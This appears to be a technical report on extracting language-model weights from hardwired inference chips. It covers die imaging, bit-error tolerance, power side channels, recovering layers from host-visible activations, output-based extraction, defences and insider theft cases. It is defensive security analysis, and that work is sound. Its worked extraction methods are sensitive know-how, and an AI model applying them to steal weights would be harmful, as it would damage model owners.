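Another part of the readout may cost more than imaging. *SoK* (2026), by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, surveys 187 papers on reverse engineering and describes sample preparation and imaging equipment that costs millions of dollars. A laboratory often starts by sacrificing one chip, cutting through all its layers to learn their materials and thicknesses. It then has to judge when to stop removing each layer so that it doesn't damage the next. The right microscope settings differ between instruments, even for the same layer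 of the same chip.

Small variations matter because the microscope also images material below the top surface. *In-Situ Thickness Measurement of Die Silicon Using Voltage Imaging for Hardware Assurance* (2023) reports that the images are very sensitive to the thickness of the silicon, so a laboratory working from the back has to thin it evenly. On an HC1 die, the laboratory would have to do this over hundreds of times the area of the chips that Puschner's team photographed.

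Aligning the images also gets harder as the imaged area grows. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026), a scoring system for reverse-engineering attacks, mentions up to 1,000 separate images for a layer. If each image of HC1 were 10,000 pixels on a side, the weight memory would need about 41,000 images, even without the overlap that software uses to join them. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) still calls accurate recognition of the features a challenge because of noise and uneven image quality.

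Failed layers could be an especially serious obstacle to reading the Hardwired-Neurons design. Suppose each attempt to prepare a layer succeeds 80% of the time, a failure ruins the chip, and the thief can grind past layers already photographed without trouble. Reading four layers then takes one extra chip on average, so the thief needs 32 chips, or two complete systems. But Liu and colleagues think one system could serve a high-volume service, so an owner might build only a few. A thief who stole one might have no way to replace a ruined chip. Replacing a ruined HC1 chip would be much easier because every card contains the same weights.

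Published research may understate what the best laboratories can do. Karadağ and colleagues found a widening gap between academic work and modern chips, and they say these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain checks. Laboratories doing such work have little reason to publish how fast they are.

### How many wrong bits a copy can contain

A thief who can accept some errors can work faster and repeat fewer layers. How many errors a model tolerates depends heavily on how its weights are stored.

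In the 16-bit format that developers often use to train models, some bits form an exponent, which sets the size of the number. One wrong exponent bit can make a small weight enormous. *RangeGuard* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and two other models by flipping random bits. Exponent errors could be catastrophic at a rate of one in a trillion, while errors in the other bits had no significant effect below one in 100,000. The test also flipped bits in the models' intermediate values, which a thief's copy would compute normally.

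A hardwired chip with small whole-number weights avoids the worst of this. As *MCEL* (2026) points out, a flipped bit can only move a quantized weight to another of its allowed levels. With 3-bit weights, a wrong bit shifts the weight by 1, 2 or 4 steps. If the thief misreads each bit with a small probability $e$ and a step has size $s$, the misreadings add an average squared error of

$$(1^2 + 2^2 + 4^2)\,e\,s^2 = 21\,e\,s^2$$

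Rounding the original weights to the nearest step of size $s$ already caused an average squared error of about $s^2/12$. Misread bits add the same amount of error when the thief gets one bit in 252 wrong for 3-bit weights, or one in 1,020 for 4-bit weights. The Puschner team's software falsely flagged about one cell in 4,100 on the 28 nm chip. If a thief misread ROM bits at that rate, the added error would be only 6% of the rounding error for 3-bit weights and 25% for 4-bit weights.

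This calculation is optimistic in one way, because a few large errors in important weights can do more harm than many small ones. It also assumes evenly spaced levels, but Taalas hasn't published its 3-bit format.

Experiments have given mixed results on how well quantized models tolerate wrong bits. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) tested language models with one-bit weights, and most versions lost little accuracy until 2 to 5% of the bits were wrong. *SANAI* (2026), however, reports that unprotected language models with 8-bit weights fell to chance at every random error rate tested, including 6%, which is far more than a competent thief should produce. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) flipped up to 64 random bits in each of four language models, which reduced them to guessing in at most 12.5%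 of runs. The damage came mostly from the few numbers that quantized models keep at higher precision, so a thief would want to check those most carefully.

None of these experiments used a 3-bit or 4-bit language model with the errors of a real ROM readout. A reasonable guess at the limit seems to be between one wrong bit in 100,000 and one in a few hundred.

### Correcting the copy

A thief with several identical chips doesn't need to know the exact limit. If three readings of a bit fail independently with probability $e$, a majority vote is wrong with a probability of about $3e^2$. An error rate of one in 4,100 would fall to one in 5.6 million, reducing the number of wrong bits in HC1's 3 gigabytes or more of weights from about 6 million to about 4,000.

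Voting across three chips triples the imaging cost, but it removes errors caused by dust, scratches and uneven polishing, which differ from chip to chip. It doesn't correct mistakes that repeat on every chip, such as reading a whole column in the wrong order or confusing two features that always look alike.

A chip that still works can help the thief find those mistakes. The thief gives the same text to the chip and the copy, with both set to choose the most likely token each time. If the copy is exact and reproduces the chip's arithmetic, the outputs should match word for word, so an early difference suggests a serious error. The output text gives little idea of where the error is, but a chip that sends intermediate values to its host is much more helpful. In Li's design, for example, the host receives the keys and values from every layer. If the inputs match and only the third number in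 a key is wrong, the mistake is probably among the weights that produce that number.

### Testing the $50,000 claim

Li claims that the Immutable Tensor Architecture raises the cost of extracting a model from $2,000 to over $50,000, but neither figure fits the rest of the paper very well.

The $2,000 estimate is for copying weights with software from an ordinary graphics processor. But Li's own breakdown lists no equipment cost and less than an hour of work, and a chart caption gives $1,000. These figures all assume that the thief already controls the machine and that the weights on it are readable. An owner choosing between a hardwired chip and encrypted storage needs a different baseline, because a thief who copies an encrypted file still has to get the key.

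The $50,000 figure looks too low. The facilities needed for physical reverse engineering rent for $5,000 to $10,000 per day, so $50,000 would cover only 5 to 10 days. Renting them for Li's three to six months would cost between $450,000 (90 days at the lower rate) and $1.8 million (180 days at the higher rate). Buying the equipment would cost $500,000 to $2 million.

The $50,000 estimate could still be right if the thief did most of the work at a desk and needed the laboratory only briefly. At 10 million pixels per second, imaging one layer of Li's proposed 520 mm² chip with 10 nm pixels would take 6 days. That would use up most or all of the $50,000 before the thief had paid for preparation or any failed attempts. At the speed Puschner's team achieved on a chip of the same 28 nm generation, the layer would take more than two years. So $50,000 is closer to a minimum than to a likely cost.

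Even the higher figures are small next to the cost of training a frontier model, which The Next Platform puts in the billions of dollars. A thief who spends $1.8 million to copy a model that cost $1 billion pays 0.18% of the original cost, and pays it only once because further copies of the file cost almost nothing. Li seems to accept this, and recommends additional protection for models that cost more than $50 million to train. For specialised models that cost $500,000 to $5 million, Li considers the barrier a practical deterrent. That is plausible if extraction costs as much as $1.8 million, because a thief might do better to train a competing model.

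Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs about 100 times as much as getting customised chips in reasonable volume. If so, a thief who spent as much on the readout as the owner spent on the chips would pay about 1% of the training cost.

### Making the chip harder to photograph

Designers can make reverse engineering harder in several ways without using a secret key. Hepp and colleagues list camouflaged cells among the measures built in before manufacture. No one seems to have published a test of such measures on a ROM large enough for a language model, so estimates of their cost and strength have to rely on smaller experiments and on the designs themselves.

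A camouflaged cell looks like another cell but works differently. In a ROM, this means making a 0 look like a 1, as in the dopant ROM that Sugawara's team read. Changing only the dopants takes up no extra area. The team estimated that reading such a ROM would take at most 16 times as many photographs. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites the same ratio and calls such inspection extremely difficult for large modern chips. At the assumed speed, a 16-fold increase would raise HC1's imaging time from 4.7 days to 75 and the rent from $11,000 to about $180,000 per layer.

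The owner would pay far more than that for masks. Liu and colleagues estimate that 16 complete mask sets at 5 nm would cost $480 million, compared with about $65 million if the weights stay in the upper wiring. Moving the weights down into the silicon could therefore raise the mask cost for the first model by as much as $415 million.

Dummy contacts look like connections but contain a thin insulating gap. A designer could put one wherever the ROM would otherwise have no contact, so that every position looked occupied. The positions already exist, so the extra area might be small, but the factory would have to make billions of dummy contacts without any of them accidentally conducting. Dummy contacts also have to differ electrically from real ones, so the charge-sensitive imaging that exposed the RP2350's antifuses might expose them too, though imaging gigabytes of weights this way could be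 slow.

Irregular placement removes the grid that makes a ROM easy to read automatically. Connections between arbitrary points take more room than rows and columns, and Li's wiring factors of 1.4 and 3 give some idea of how much more. The thief would have to trace wires, as laboratories already do with ordinary logic, and could make many more mistakes. But if every chip on a platform used the same irregular layout, the thief would have to work it out only once, perhaps using a chip whose weights are public.

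A designer can also encode the weights so that each misread bit does more damage. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several formats using one table of about 16.8 million weights from Llama 3 8B. A single wrong bit changed one weight in the unquantized table and 70 in a common quantized format. In simulations of two formats in which later blocks depend on earlier ones, it changed 7.3 million weights in one and 16.8 million in the other. The paper studied deliberate bit flips, not readout, but a thief copying such a table would need almost perfect images. The chip's own memory would also need to be almost perfect, since one manufacturing defect could ruin the table in the same way. The encoding also requires a decoder between the memory and the arithmetic, and a chip that multiplies where it stores each weight has no place for one.

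A protective mesh is a pattern of fine wires over the chip, with a circuit that raises an alarm if someone cuts or bridges them. It needs wiring space in an upper layer and room for the monitoring circuit, which is modest compared with tripling the area. While the chip has power, the mesh can make it harder to probe the circuits underneath. It does little to stop a thief from reading the weights with a microscope, because the thief can disconnect the chip and grind away the mesh along with everything else above the weights. Even if a battery kept the alarm running, the alarm couldn't trigger the erasure of weights stored in mask ROM, because they are fixed when the chip is made.

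## What the chip gives away while it runs

Photographing a chip's weights destroys the chip, but a thief can also try to infer them from a working chip by sending it inputs and measuring the power it draws or the electromagnetic field around it. Researchers have extracted cryptographic keys from smart cards this way since the 1990s. An intruder who controls the host may not need instruments, because the chip's outputs can also reveal weights.

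### Guessing one weight from the power it uses

A digital chip uses much of its energy when bits change between 0 and 1. The energy needed to write a new number into a register (a small store for one number) therefore depends roughly on how many bits have to change. If the register starts at zero, this is how many 1s the new number contains.

Suppose a chip multiplies its input by a secret weight, and an attacker knows that the weight is 3, 5 or 7. The attacker can use correlation power analysis to find out which it is.

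1. The attacker sends several known inputs and records the power used for each. One such recording is called a trace.
2. For each possible weight, the attacker calculates the products and counts their 1s.
3. The attacker calculates how closely each set of counts follows the measurements. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Input | 1s in product if weight is 3 | 1s if weight is 5 | 1s if weight is 7 | Measured power (arbitrary units) |
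|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 41 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 29 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 40 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 52 |
| Correlation with power | −0.74 | 1.00 | 0.25 | |

If the weight is 5, a weight of 10 would match the attacker's measurements just as well, because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits. The attacker can usually tell the two apart at the next step, when the chip adds another product and the two weights give different sums.

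In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used power measurements to attack a real microcontroller running a network with only 67 weights. They first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights to learn how the board's power use varies with the product of a weight and an input. They then recovered one unknown 32-bit weight exactly in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and every time with 263 or more. The conditions were very favourable to the attack, because they practised on the same board they attacked, and it ran at 7.37 MHz and did each multiplication in software, one at a time.

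With a hardwired chip, a thief could practise on one from the same platform that contains a public model.

### Why billions of parallel multiplications help the defender

Constant weights help the attacker because every new measurement adds to the earlier ones. Li concedes that the Immutable Tensor Architecture's fixed weights would produce repeatable power signatures. An owner who suspects someone has been measuring a device can change a cryptographic key, but can change hardwired weights only by replacing the chip.

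Parallel circuits make the measurements much harder to interpret. If a chip does $N$ multiplications at once and each adds a similar amount of variation to the power, the right guess for one weight has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{N}$ with the total. With $n$ traces, wrong guesses typically reach correlations of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ by chance. For the right guess to stand out by a factor of four, the attacker needs

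$$n \approx 16N$$

With 4,096 multiplications at once, that is about 66,000 traces. With all 16.8 million multiplications in one large table at once, it is about 270 million, which would take five months to collect from a chip that produces 20 tokens per second but less than five hours from one as fast as HC1. These rough figures assume the chip has no other noise. A small electromagnetic probe can reduce $N$ because it picks up mostly the circuits beneath it.

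An attacker can use the same traces for every weight, so a model with billions of weights doesn't need billions of times as many traces, but the amount of computation does grow with the number of weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of one attack on a model with about 11 million weights at more than $5,000. At the same cost per weight, attacking a model with 8 billion weights would cost about $3.6 million. That attack had to consider roughly 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight. The quantization that makes a model small enough to hardwire also makes its weights easier to guess, because a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. If the cost is proportional to the number of possible values, attacking an 8-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights would cost a couple of thousand dollars.

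### What experiments have recovered

*CSI Neural Network* (2018) described an early attack on neural networks in small embedded devices. Researchers have since attacked faster chips, but they still recover very few weights from real hardware.

In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held an electromagnetic probe over an Nvidia Jetson, a small graphics processor for robots and similar devices. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. Combining three leaks from the same trace cut this to about 10,000 for one weight. To isolate each weight, they set three of every four inputs to zero. A language model's users can't do that, because they choose words, which the model then turns into numbers.

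Horvath and colleagues also put an antenna one metre from a larger graphics processor, with glass in between, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They targeted one weight in each of three tables and assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one table, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They say that exploiting this leak isn't yet practical.

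Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker trying to recover a whole trained network from perfect, noise-free measurements. With 150,000 traces, the attacker still couldn't get every weight of a small network exactly right, whereas recovering a standard encryption key takes fewer than ten. One reason is that 16-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds off small differences, so two neighbouring weights often lead to the same sum. But a thief doesn't need an exact copy, and 5,000 traces were enough to produce a copy as accurate as the original.

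| Target | Evidence | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight on a microcontroller (Fillo and colleagues) | Measured | 171, after 50,000 for practice | Exact 32-bit value in 99% of attempts |
| First layer of a two-layer image network (Horvath and colleagues) | Measured | Typically 100,000–300,000 | All 288 weights |
| Llama 3.2 1B, three chosen weights (Horvath and colleagues) | Measured, with neighbouring weights known | 2 million | One weight ranked first |
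| 8-layer image network, about 550,000 weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | Simulated, no noise | 5,000 | Working copy |
| VGG-11, about 9.7 million weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | Simulated, no noise | 20,000 | Working copy |
| ResNet-18, about 11 million weights (Qaiss and colleagues) | Simulated, no noise | 200,000 | Failed |

The largest model attacked in these experiments was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights, but the attack recovered almost nothing. VGG-11 is the largest model from which anyone has recovered a working copy, and that was only in simulation.

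ResNet-18 is only slightly larger than VGG-11, but its weights were much harder to recover because it has 21 layers instead of 11. The attacker has to recover the layers in order, because guessing a weight requires knowing the numbers that enter its layer. Trained networks also discard detail from layer to layer, so the numbers in later layers vary less and reveal less. In these simulations, the number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth.

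Noise made the attack far less successful. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier attack on a Jetson and simulated 12.24 million traces of a trained image network. They correctly recovered 33.9% of the first layer's weights and 1.74% of the second's.

These results are more reassuring for owners of large models on graphics processors than for owners of hardwired chips. The rounding problem comes from floating-point arithmetic, and Qaiss and colleagues say that integer arithmetic, which they didn't test, may be easier to attack. Li and Liu's designs use integer circuits to multiply by small fixed numbers. However, most of these attacks track a sum that grows one product at a time, while a hardwired layer adds many products at once. That isn't a complete defence, since *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attack on a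 tree of adders that stores its intermediate sums in registers. The same survey reports that another attack needed 100,000 traces to recover nine integer weights.

#### Analog and other in-memory chips

Wang and colleagues simulated a resistive-memory chip with a small image network spread over 23 arrays. They assumed the attacker could measure each array's power separately and knew how the arrays worked. Arrays that started at the same moment belonged to the same layer. The number of times an array's converters ran showed how many of its columns were in use. In one layer, for example, most arrays ran each converter 16 times and a few only 12, which revealed that the layer had 120 outputs.

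The method revealed the network's whole architecture but none of its weights. It also needed good instruments, since at 200 million samples per second it failed even without noise.

Read, Li and Yu (2022) went after the weights themselves in *A Method for Reverse Engineering Neural Network Parameters from Compute-in-Memory Accelerators*. The physics of an array shows why that is harder. If an attacker applies a voltage $V$ to one row and none to the others, the cells in that row use a total power of

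$$P = V^2 \sum_j G_j$$

where $G_j$ is the conductance of the cell in column $j$. With 0.2 volts across cells of 10 and 30 microsiemens, that is 1.6 microwatts. Cells of 20 and 20 microsiemens would use exactly the same power. So the total shows how much conductance a row has but not how it is divided among the cells. The converters may reveal the rest, because in Wang's simulation their energy use depended on the value they were converting, and each converter handled its columns one after another.

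All these attacks need equipment close to the chip. A remote intruder may be able to read a server's own power counters, but Qaiss and colleagues doubt that the readings are detailed enough to reveal weights.

### When the host sees the numbers in between

A remote intruder may be able to steal weights from the Immutable Tensor Architecture without measuring the chip's power use. The host computes attention, and some of the lists of numbers that pass between it and the chip are related by simple multiplication. Li doesn't discuss this as a way to steal weights, and nobody has tried it on a chip. The calculation below is based on Li's description of the interface.

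Take a linear layer $y = xW$ with two inputs and two outputs, and suppose the host sees these two exchanges:

- It sends (1, 2) and receives (4, 5).
- It sends (3, 1) and receives (7, 0).

Call the weights that produce the first output $a$ and $b$. Then $a + 2b = 4$ and $3a + b = 7$, so $a = 2$ and $b = 1$. The second outputs give $c + 2d = 5$ and $3c + d = 0$, so $c = -1$ and $d = 3$. The complete table is

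$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

To solve for a layer's weights, the attacker needs as many input-output pairs as the layer has inputs, and no input vector may be a linear combination of the others. If the input vectors are the rows of a matrix $X$ and the matching output vectors are the rows of $Y$, the weight matrix is $W = X^{-1}Y$.

In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the host sends 4,096 numbers and gets back the queries, keys and values. An attacker who recorded 4,096 suitable exchanges could work out all three weight tables that produce them, which together hold about 50 million weights. Llama models rescale each list of numbers before multiplying it, but an attacker can allow for that. Li estimates that the chip itself needs 64 microseconds to process a token through all its layers, so 4,096 tokens would take about a quarter of a second of chip time.

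Those 50 million weights are only 0.7% of the model. The other layers are harder to recover because the host doesn't get both the input and the output of any single multiplication. After the host returns the first layer's attention results, the chip passes them through a feed-forward block, which contains a nonlinear step, and then multiplies the result by the second layer's tables. The host has only the initial input and the final output, so it can't separate the tables by solving linear equations.

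A dishonest host could hold the earlier layers constant and vary only what enters one layer. That would split the problem of copying a 32-layer model into 32 much smaller problems, each covering one feed-forward block of about 135 million weights. An attacker might then be able to train a copy of each block separately. This could also help an attacker who measures the chip's power use, who would rely less on having recovered the earlier layers first.

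#### How much rounding helps

Rounding can make the calculated weights wrong if the inputs are similar. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and the host sends (10, 10) and (10, 11). The correct outputs are 30 and 31. If rounding turns 31 into 32, the equations give weights of 1 and 2 instead.

An intruder who controls the host can avoid this by using one input at a time, as with an analog array, and making it large. Li's chip returns 16-bit numbers, which should be precise enough to tell 16 possible weights apart. If noise remains, the attacker can average several answers and round the result to the nearest allowed weight. A chip could reject such unnatural inputs, but it would have to detect them, and ordinary text also produces thousands of different lists.

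#### Closing the gap

The better remedy is to compute attention on the chip. To increase speed, Li suggests adding 256 megabytes of on-chip memory for 2,000 tokens of text, at about $8 per unit. That seems too little, because at the 16 kilobytes of keys and values per layer that Li assumes, 2,048 tokens need a gigabyte. With Li's figure for memory density, this would take about 170 mm², or 5% of the 3,680 mm² that Li reports for the 7-billion-weight model. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the memory would be worth adding to hide the intermediate values. The chip would also have to look up the embeddings and choose the next token itself.

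### What the answers alone can reveal

A chip that accepts and returns only tokens gives away far less. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each answer token carries at most 15 bits of information. The model's 7 billion weights contain up to 28 billion bits at 4 bits each, so recovering arbitrary weights would take at least 1.9 billion tokens. Generating that many would take three years of continuous use at 20 tokens per second, or about 31 hours at HC1's speed. These times are lower limits because real answers are partly predictable and carry less information, and nobody knows how to work back from them to the weights of a large language model.

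Detailed outputs have already exposed part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, through the public interface for under $20. That layer turns a fairly short list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the short list had only two numbers, every list of scores would be a mixture of the same two patterns, however large the vocabulary was. An attacker who collects enough lists of scores can work out how many patterns there are and what they look like.

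The result isn't an exact copy of the final table. The attacker can't tell two patterns from certain mixtures of them, because the model would give the same scores if its earlier layers changed to match. The other layers stay hidden, and they hold most of the weights. In Llama-2-7B, the final table has about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Li's chip would also be open to this attack, because it sends all 32,000 scores to the host for every token.

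Other attacks recover complete networks, but only small ones. They work on networks with ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, the output of a network that computes $3 \times \max(0,\, 2x - 4)$ is flat until $x = 2$ and then rises by 6 for each unit of $x$. An attacker who finds the bend and the slope knows how the network behaves everywhere. A larger network has many such bends, and an attacker can search for them one at a time.

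According to Qaiss and colleagues, these attacks usually need 64-bit arithmetic and fairly simple networks. With fewer bits, the output moves in small jumps that hide the real bends. Llama models also use a smooth function instead of ReLU, so they have no sharp bends to find. Some versions work even when the network returns only its top choice, without scores, so hiding the scores isn't a complete defence in principle. In 2026, Coqueret and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of network by using electromagnetic measurements to see which ReLUs were active. Combining queries with measurements could matter for a stolen chip, because its holder can do both at the same time.

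Nobody seems to have recovered all the weights of a language model from its answers. Distillation is much easier, but it only produces an imitation with new weights. A thief can also combine the two approaches by keeping the layers that an attack recovers and retraining the rest. In Qaiss's experiments, this took much less data than training a complete substitute.

### What the defences cost

#### Hiding the power signal

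Masking is the most thorough defence against power analysis. The chip splits each secret calculation into random parts, so that no single part reveals the secret. Software can split a weight differently each time it runs, but a hardwired chip can't because its weights are fixed. It can split the input instead:

$$xW = (x - r)\,W + r\,W$$

Here $r$ is a new random list for every calculation. The attacker doesn't know the numbers that enter either multiplication, so they can't predict the power either one uses. An attacker who combines measurements of both can still make progress, but needs many more measurements.

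Masking requires the chip to do every multiplication twice, which halves its speed or doubles its circuitry. Nonlinear steps need further protection because their results can't simply be added together. Li estimates, without measuring, that masking and added noise would increase chip area and power by 10 to 20%. That looks too low for masking a whole model, though it may be realistic for noise alone.

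Adding noise is cheaper but weaker, since an attacker can average it away. Doubling the random variation in each trace means the attacker needs about four times as many traces. Li estimates that adding power noise and varying the clock costs $2 to $5 per unit. That is worth the money against someone with a few hours of access, but much less useful against a thief who keeps the chip for a year.

Metal shielding would block an antenna across the room, according to Horvath and colleagues, but a thief with the device can remove the shielding. For analog chips, Wang and colleagues suggest random delays and dummy operations. In the layer with 120 outputs, running every converter the full 16 times would hide the number of columns and require about 7% more conversions. These measures hide the architecture, but Wang and colleagues didn't test whether they would also protect the weights.

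#### Limiting answers and questions

Returning only the chosen token, without any scores, takes almost no extra hardware and blocks the known attack on the final layer. However, some honest customers use the scores to compare answers or judge how sure the model is, and they would lose that ability. The chip could instead add random noise to the scores, but averaging 100 answers to the same question removes 90% of the noise. Always adding the same noise to the same answer prevents this, though customers still get less accurate scores.

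Query limits work only if an attacker needs far more queries than an honest customer. They can't protect the first layer of Li's design, because an attacker needs only 4,096 exchanges and ordinary use at 20 tokens per second produces that many in under four minutes. They are more promising for a chip that returns only tokens. If the owner allowed each account a million tokens a day, an attacker with one account would need at least five years to collect 1.9 billion. An attacker with many accounts would need less time, and one who had the chip could ignore any limit that the server enforces. The chip could enforce the limit itself, but customers buy a chip like HC1 for its speed, and a limit would keep them from making full use of it.

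The limit is also hard to set. Nobody can calculate how many answers a model can safely give, because AI inference lacks the research that Gekker and colleagues credit for the safety of HSMs.

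## Copies of the weights outside the chip, and theft of the chip itself

A thief has no reason to grind down a chip or measure its power use if the same weights are easier to get somewhere else. Hardwiring removes the weight file from the server that runs the model, but the developer still has the original, and several of the companies that make the chip have to handle the weights in some form. Each finished chip is also a copy, and a thief who steals one can run the model without extracting the weights.

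### From the master file to the packaged chip

The first copy of the weights is the developer's master file, usually at 16 bits per weight. A thief would most want this copy, because quantization hasn't reduced its accuracy and it is the easiest to train further. The developer will nearly always keep it after the chips go into service, since the next chip may need the same model quantized differently.

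Conversion software then quantizes the weights and works out where each one goes on the chip. The resulting layout file lists the outline and position of every shape on every layer. A mask maker draws those shapes on plates, and the foundry uses the plates to print the layers onto wafers. Testers check the dies on each wafer, and a packaging company cuts the wafer apart and mounts the dies that passed.

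| Stage | Form of the weights | Who can read them | Typical protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 16-bit master file | Staff with access to the model | Encrypted storage, access controls |
| Conversion | Quantized weights, then layout file | Developer or chip company, and any design contractors | Encrypted storage and transfer, contracts |
| Mask making | Layout data, then plates | Mask maker, or the foundry's own mask shop | Isolated networks, guarded premises |
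| Foundry | Plates and patterned wafers | Engineers who look for defects | Isolated networks, guarded premises, camera bans |
| Testing | Finished wafers and test data | Test engineers, if a test mode exposes the ROM | Self-tests that output only a checksum |
| Packaging | Loose dies | Anyone who takes a die and has a laboratory | Guarding and counting the dies |

Encryption can protect the files in storage and in transit between companies, but the machines used in manufacturing, such as the tools that draw masks, need the unencrypted pattern. A hardwired model therefore exists in readable form at several companies before the chip is first used. A developer who buys ordinary graphics processors doesn't have to share the weights with the chipmaker.

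The number of people who handle the weights depends partly on who runs the conversion. Bajic writes that Taalas receives the model from outside, that 24 people brought HC1 to market, and that the company relies on external partners. A developer with secret weights would have to trust everyone in these groups who handled the model, and now AMD as well. The developer could instead run the conversion software on its own premises, using tools and a base layout from the chip company, but the mask maker and the foundry would still receive the weights.

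### Why a layout file can be worth more than a chip

The layout file lists the exact shapes that someone photographing a chip has to reconstruct. Suppose a ROM stores each 1 as a square of metal on a grid with a spacing of 50 nm. The file gives the coordinates of every square. A square at 350 nm across and 100 nm up is in column 7, row 2, so that bit is a 1. A program can read the whole chip this way, with no polishing and no errors from dust. Photographing two layers of HC1 might cost between $23,000 and $3 million, whereas decoding the file would take little more than an ordinary computer and someone who understands the format.

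The file also shows a thief where the security circuits are, including the fuse that disables the test mode. The thief could even use it to have more chips made at a compatible foundry. A stolen chip works immediately, but getting a copy of the weights from it is much harder than from the file.

The masks used to make the chips are also valuable to a thief because they contain the weights. Liu and colleagues estimate that each chip in their design needs 70 masks, of which 60 are the same for all 16 chips. The other 10 carry the wiring that holds the weights, so 160 masks hold the hardwired part of the model. Mask patterns are usually four times larger than the printed circuit and have at most a thin transparent membrane over them to keep dust off, so a laboratory could photograph them without grinding away any layers. Mask makers also scan the masks for defects and compare the images with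 the layout data. Stealing a mask would interrupt production and soon be noticed, but a dishonest employee could copy the data without taking the mask.

### What insiders have taken from chip companies

Recent court cases show insiders taking secrets out of well-guarded chip companies, often using only a phone. In August 2023, Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for its equipment supplier Tokyo Electron, met a former colleague in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters. The colleague opened a file about the 2-nanometre process on his work laptop and let Chen photograph it. The news site Domino Theory took these details from the court's summary of the facts. In May 2025, a second engineer opened a confidential file remotely from a private home so Chen could photograph it. A third had borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent Chen pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation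 after 2 nanometres. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞*, some of the photos were taken in a Hsinchu bar and in TSMC's packaging and testing plant in Tainan.

TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, nearly two years after that first meeting. On 27 April 2026, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison and the other three engineers to between two and six years (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case*, 2026). It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million, about $4.7 million, which the court may suspend if the company pays the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. The 10-year and six-year sentences became final on 30 July, when the Supreme Court rejected both men's appeals (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret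 leak case*, 2026).

According to 聯合新聞網, a manager at the subsidiary deleted Chen's pictures from the company's cloud storage, but the files reappeared for unknown reasons and she then reported the matter. Investigators also found other TSMC secrets in the cloud storage. Tokyo Electron said after the first indictments that it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre technology had reached third parties.

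Taiwanese prosecutors have since brought more cases, which the courts have yet to decide:

- On 20 July 2026 they indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for copying 21 documents for use in China. He allegedly took them home to study, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*. Prosecutors say TSMC recovered all the copies, as AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports.
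- On 10 August they indicted a former senior engineer at Nanya, a memory-chip maker, for secretly filming confidential information to get a well-paid job in China. The report is Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026).
- They are also investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom the company accuses of passing secrets to Intel. The authorities have begun seizing his shares and property, writes Zafar (2026), in *Taiwan Erases TSMC Executive From ITRI Website After He Joined Intel*.

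Two American cases are closer to chip design. In February 2026, a grand jury indicted three engineers over secrets from Google and other companies, some of them about processor security and cryptography. Jacobs, in *Former Google engineers charged with stealing Tensor chip trade secrets*, reports that one of them allegedly sent more than 300 files to a foreign communications service. After Google cut off her access, she and her husband allegedly photographed hundreds of screens, according to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*. In the second case, a jury convicted another former Google engineer of stealing information about the company's AI chips in 2022 and 2023, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*. The article adds that Google makes engineers do their most sensitive work in rooms where outside phones and computers aren't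 allowed.

None of these reports describes the theft of a customer's layout file or a model's weights, though court records don't include thefts that nobody noticed. The thieves mostly took documents, which are small enough to photograph. The weights in HC1 take up at least 3 gigabytes, or 6 billion characters when written out as text, so photographing them at 5,000 characters per screen would take at least 1.2 million photographs. A thief would have to copy them electronically, which a company can detect or block more easily than someone photographing a laptop screen. But the 300 files allegedly left Google electronically, and a borrowed password gives access to a layout file as easily as to a process document.

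### Dividing manufacture between two plants

Split manufacturing reduces what any one factory can learn about a chip. One plant makes the transistors and lower wiring, and a second adds the upper wiring. The upper wires are coarser, so an older plant can make them. Chipmaking is usually split this way because only a few companies can make the most advanced transistors, and a government or a cautious customer may not trust any of them with a whole design.

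IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded test chips of this kind in the 2010s, so the method can produce working chips. It is less certain that the method hides the design. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri showed in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013) that the first plant can often guess the missing wires, because design software tends to place gates close together if a wire will connect them. Using such clues, the researchers correctly restored 96% of the missing connections in their test circuits.

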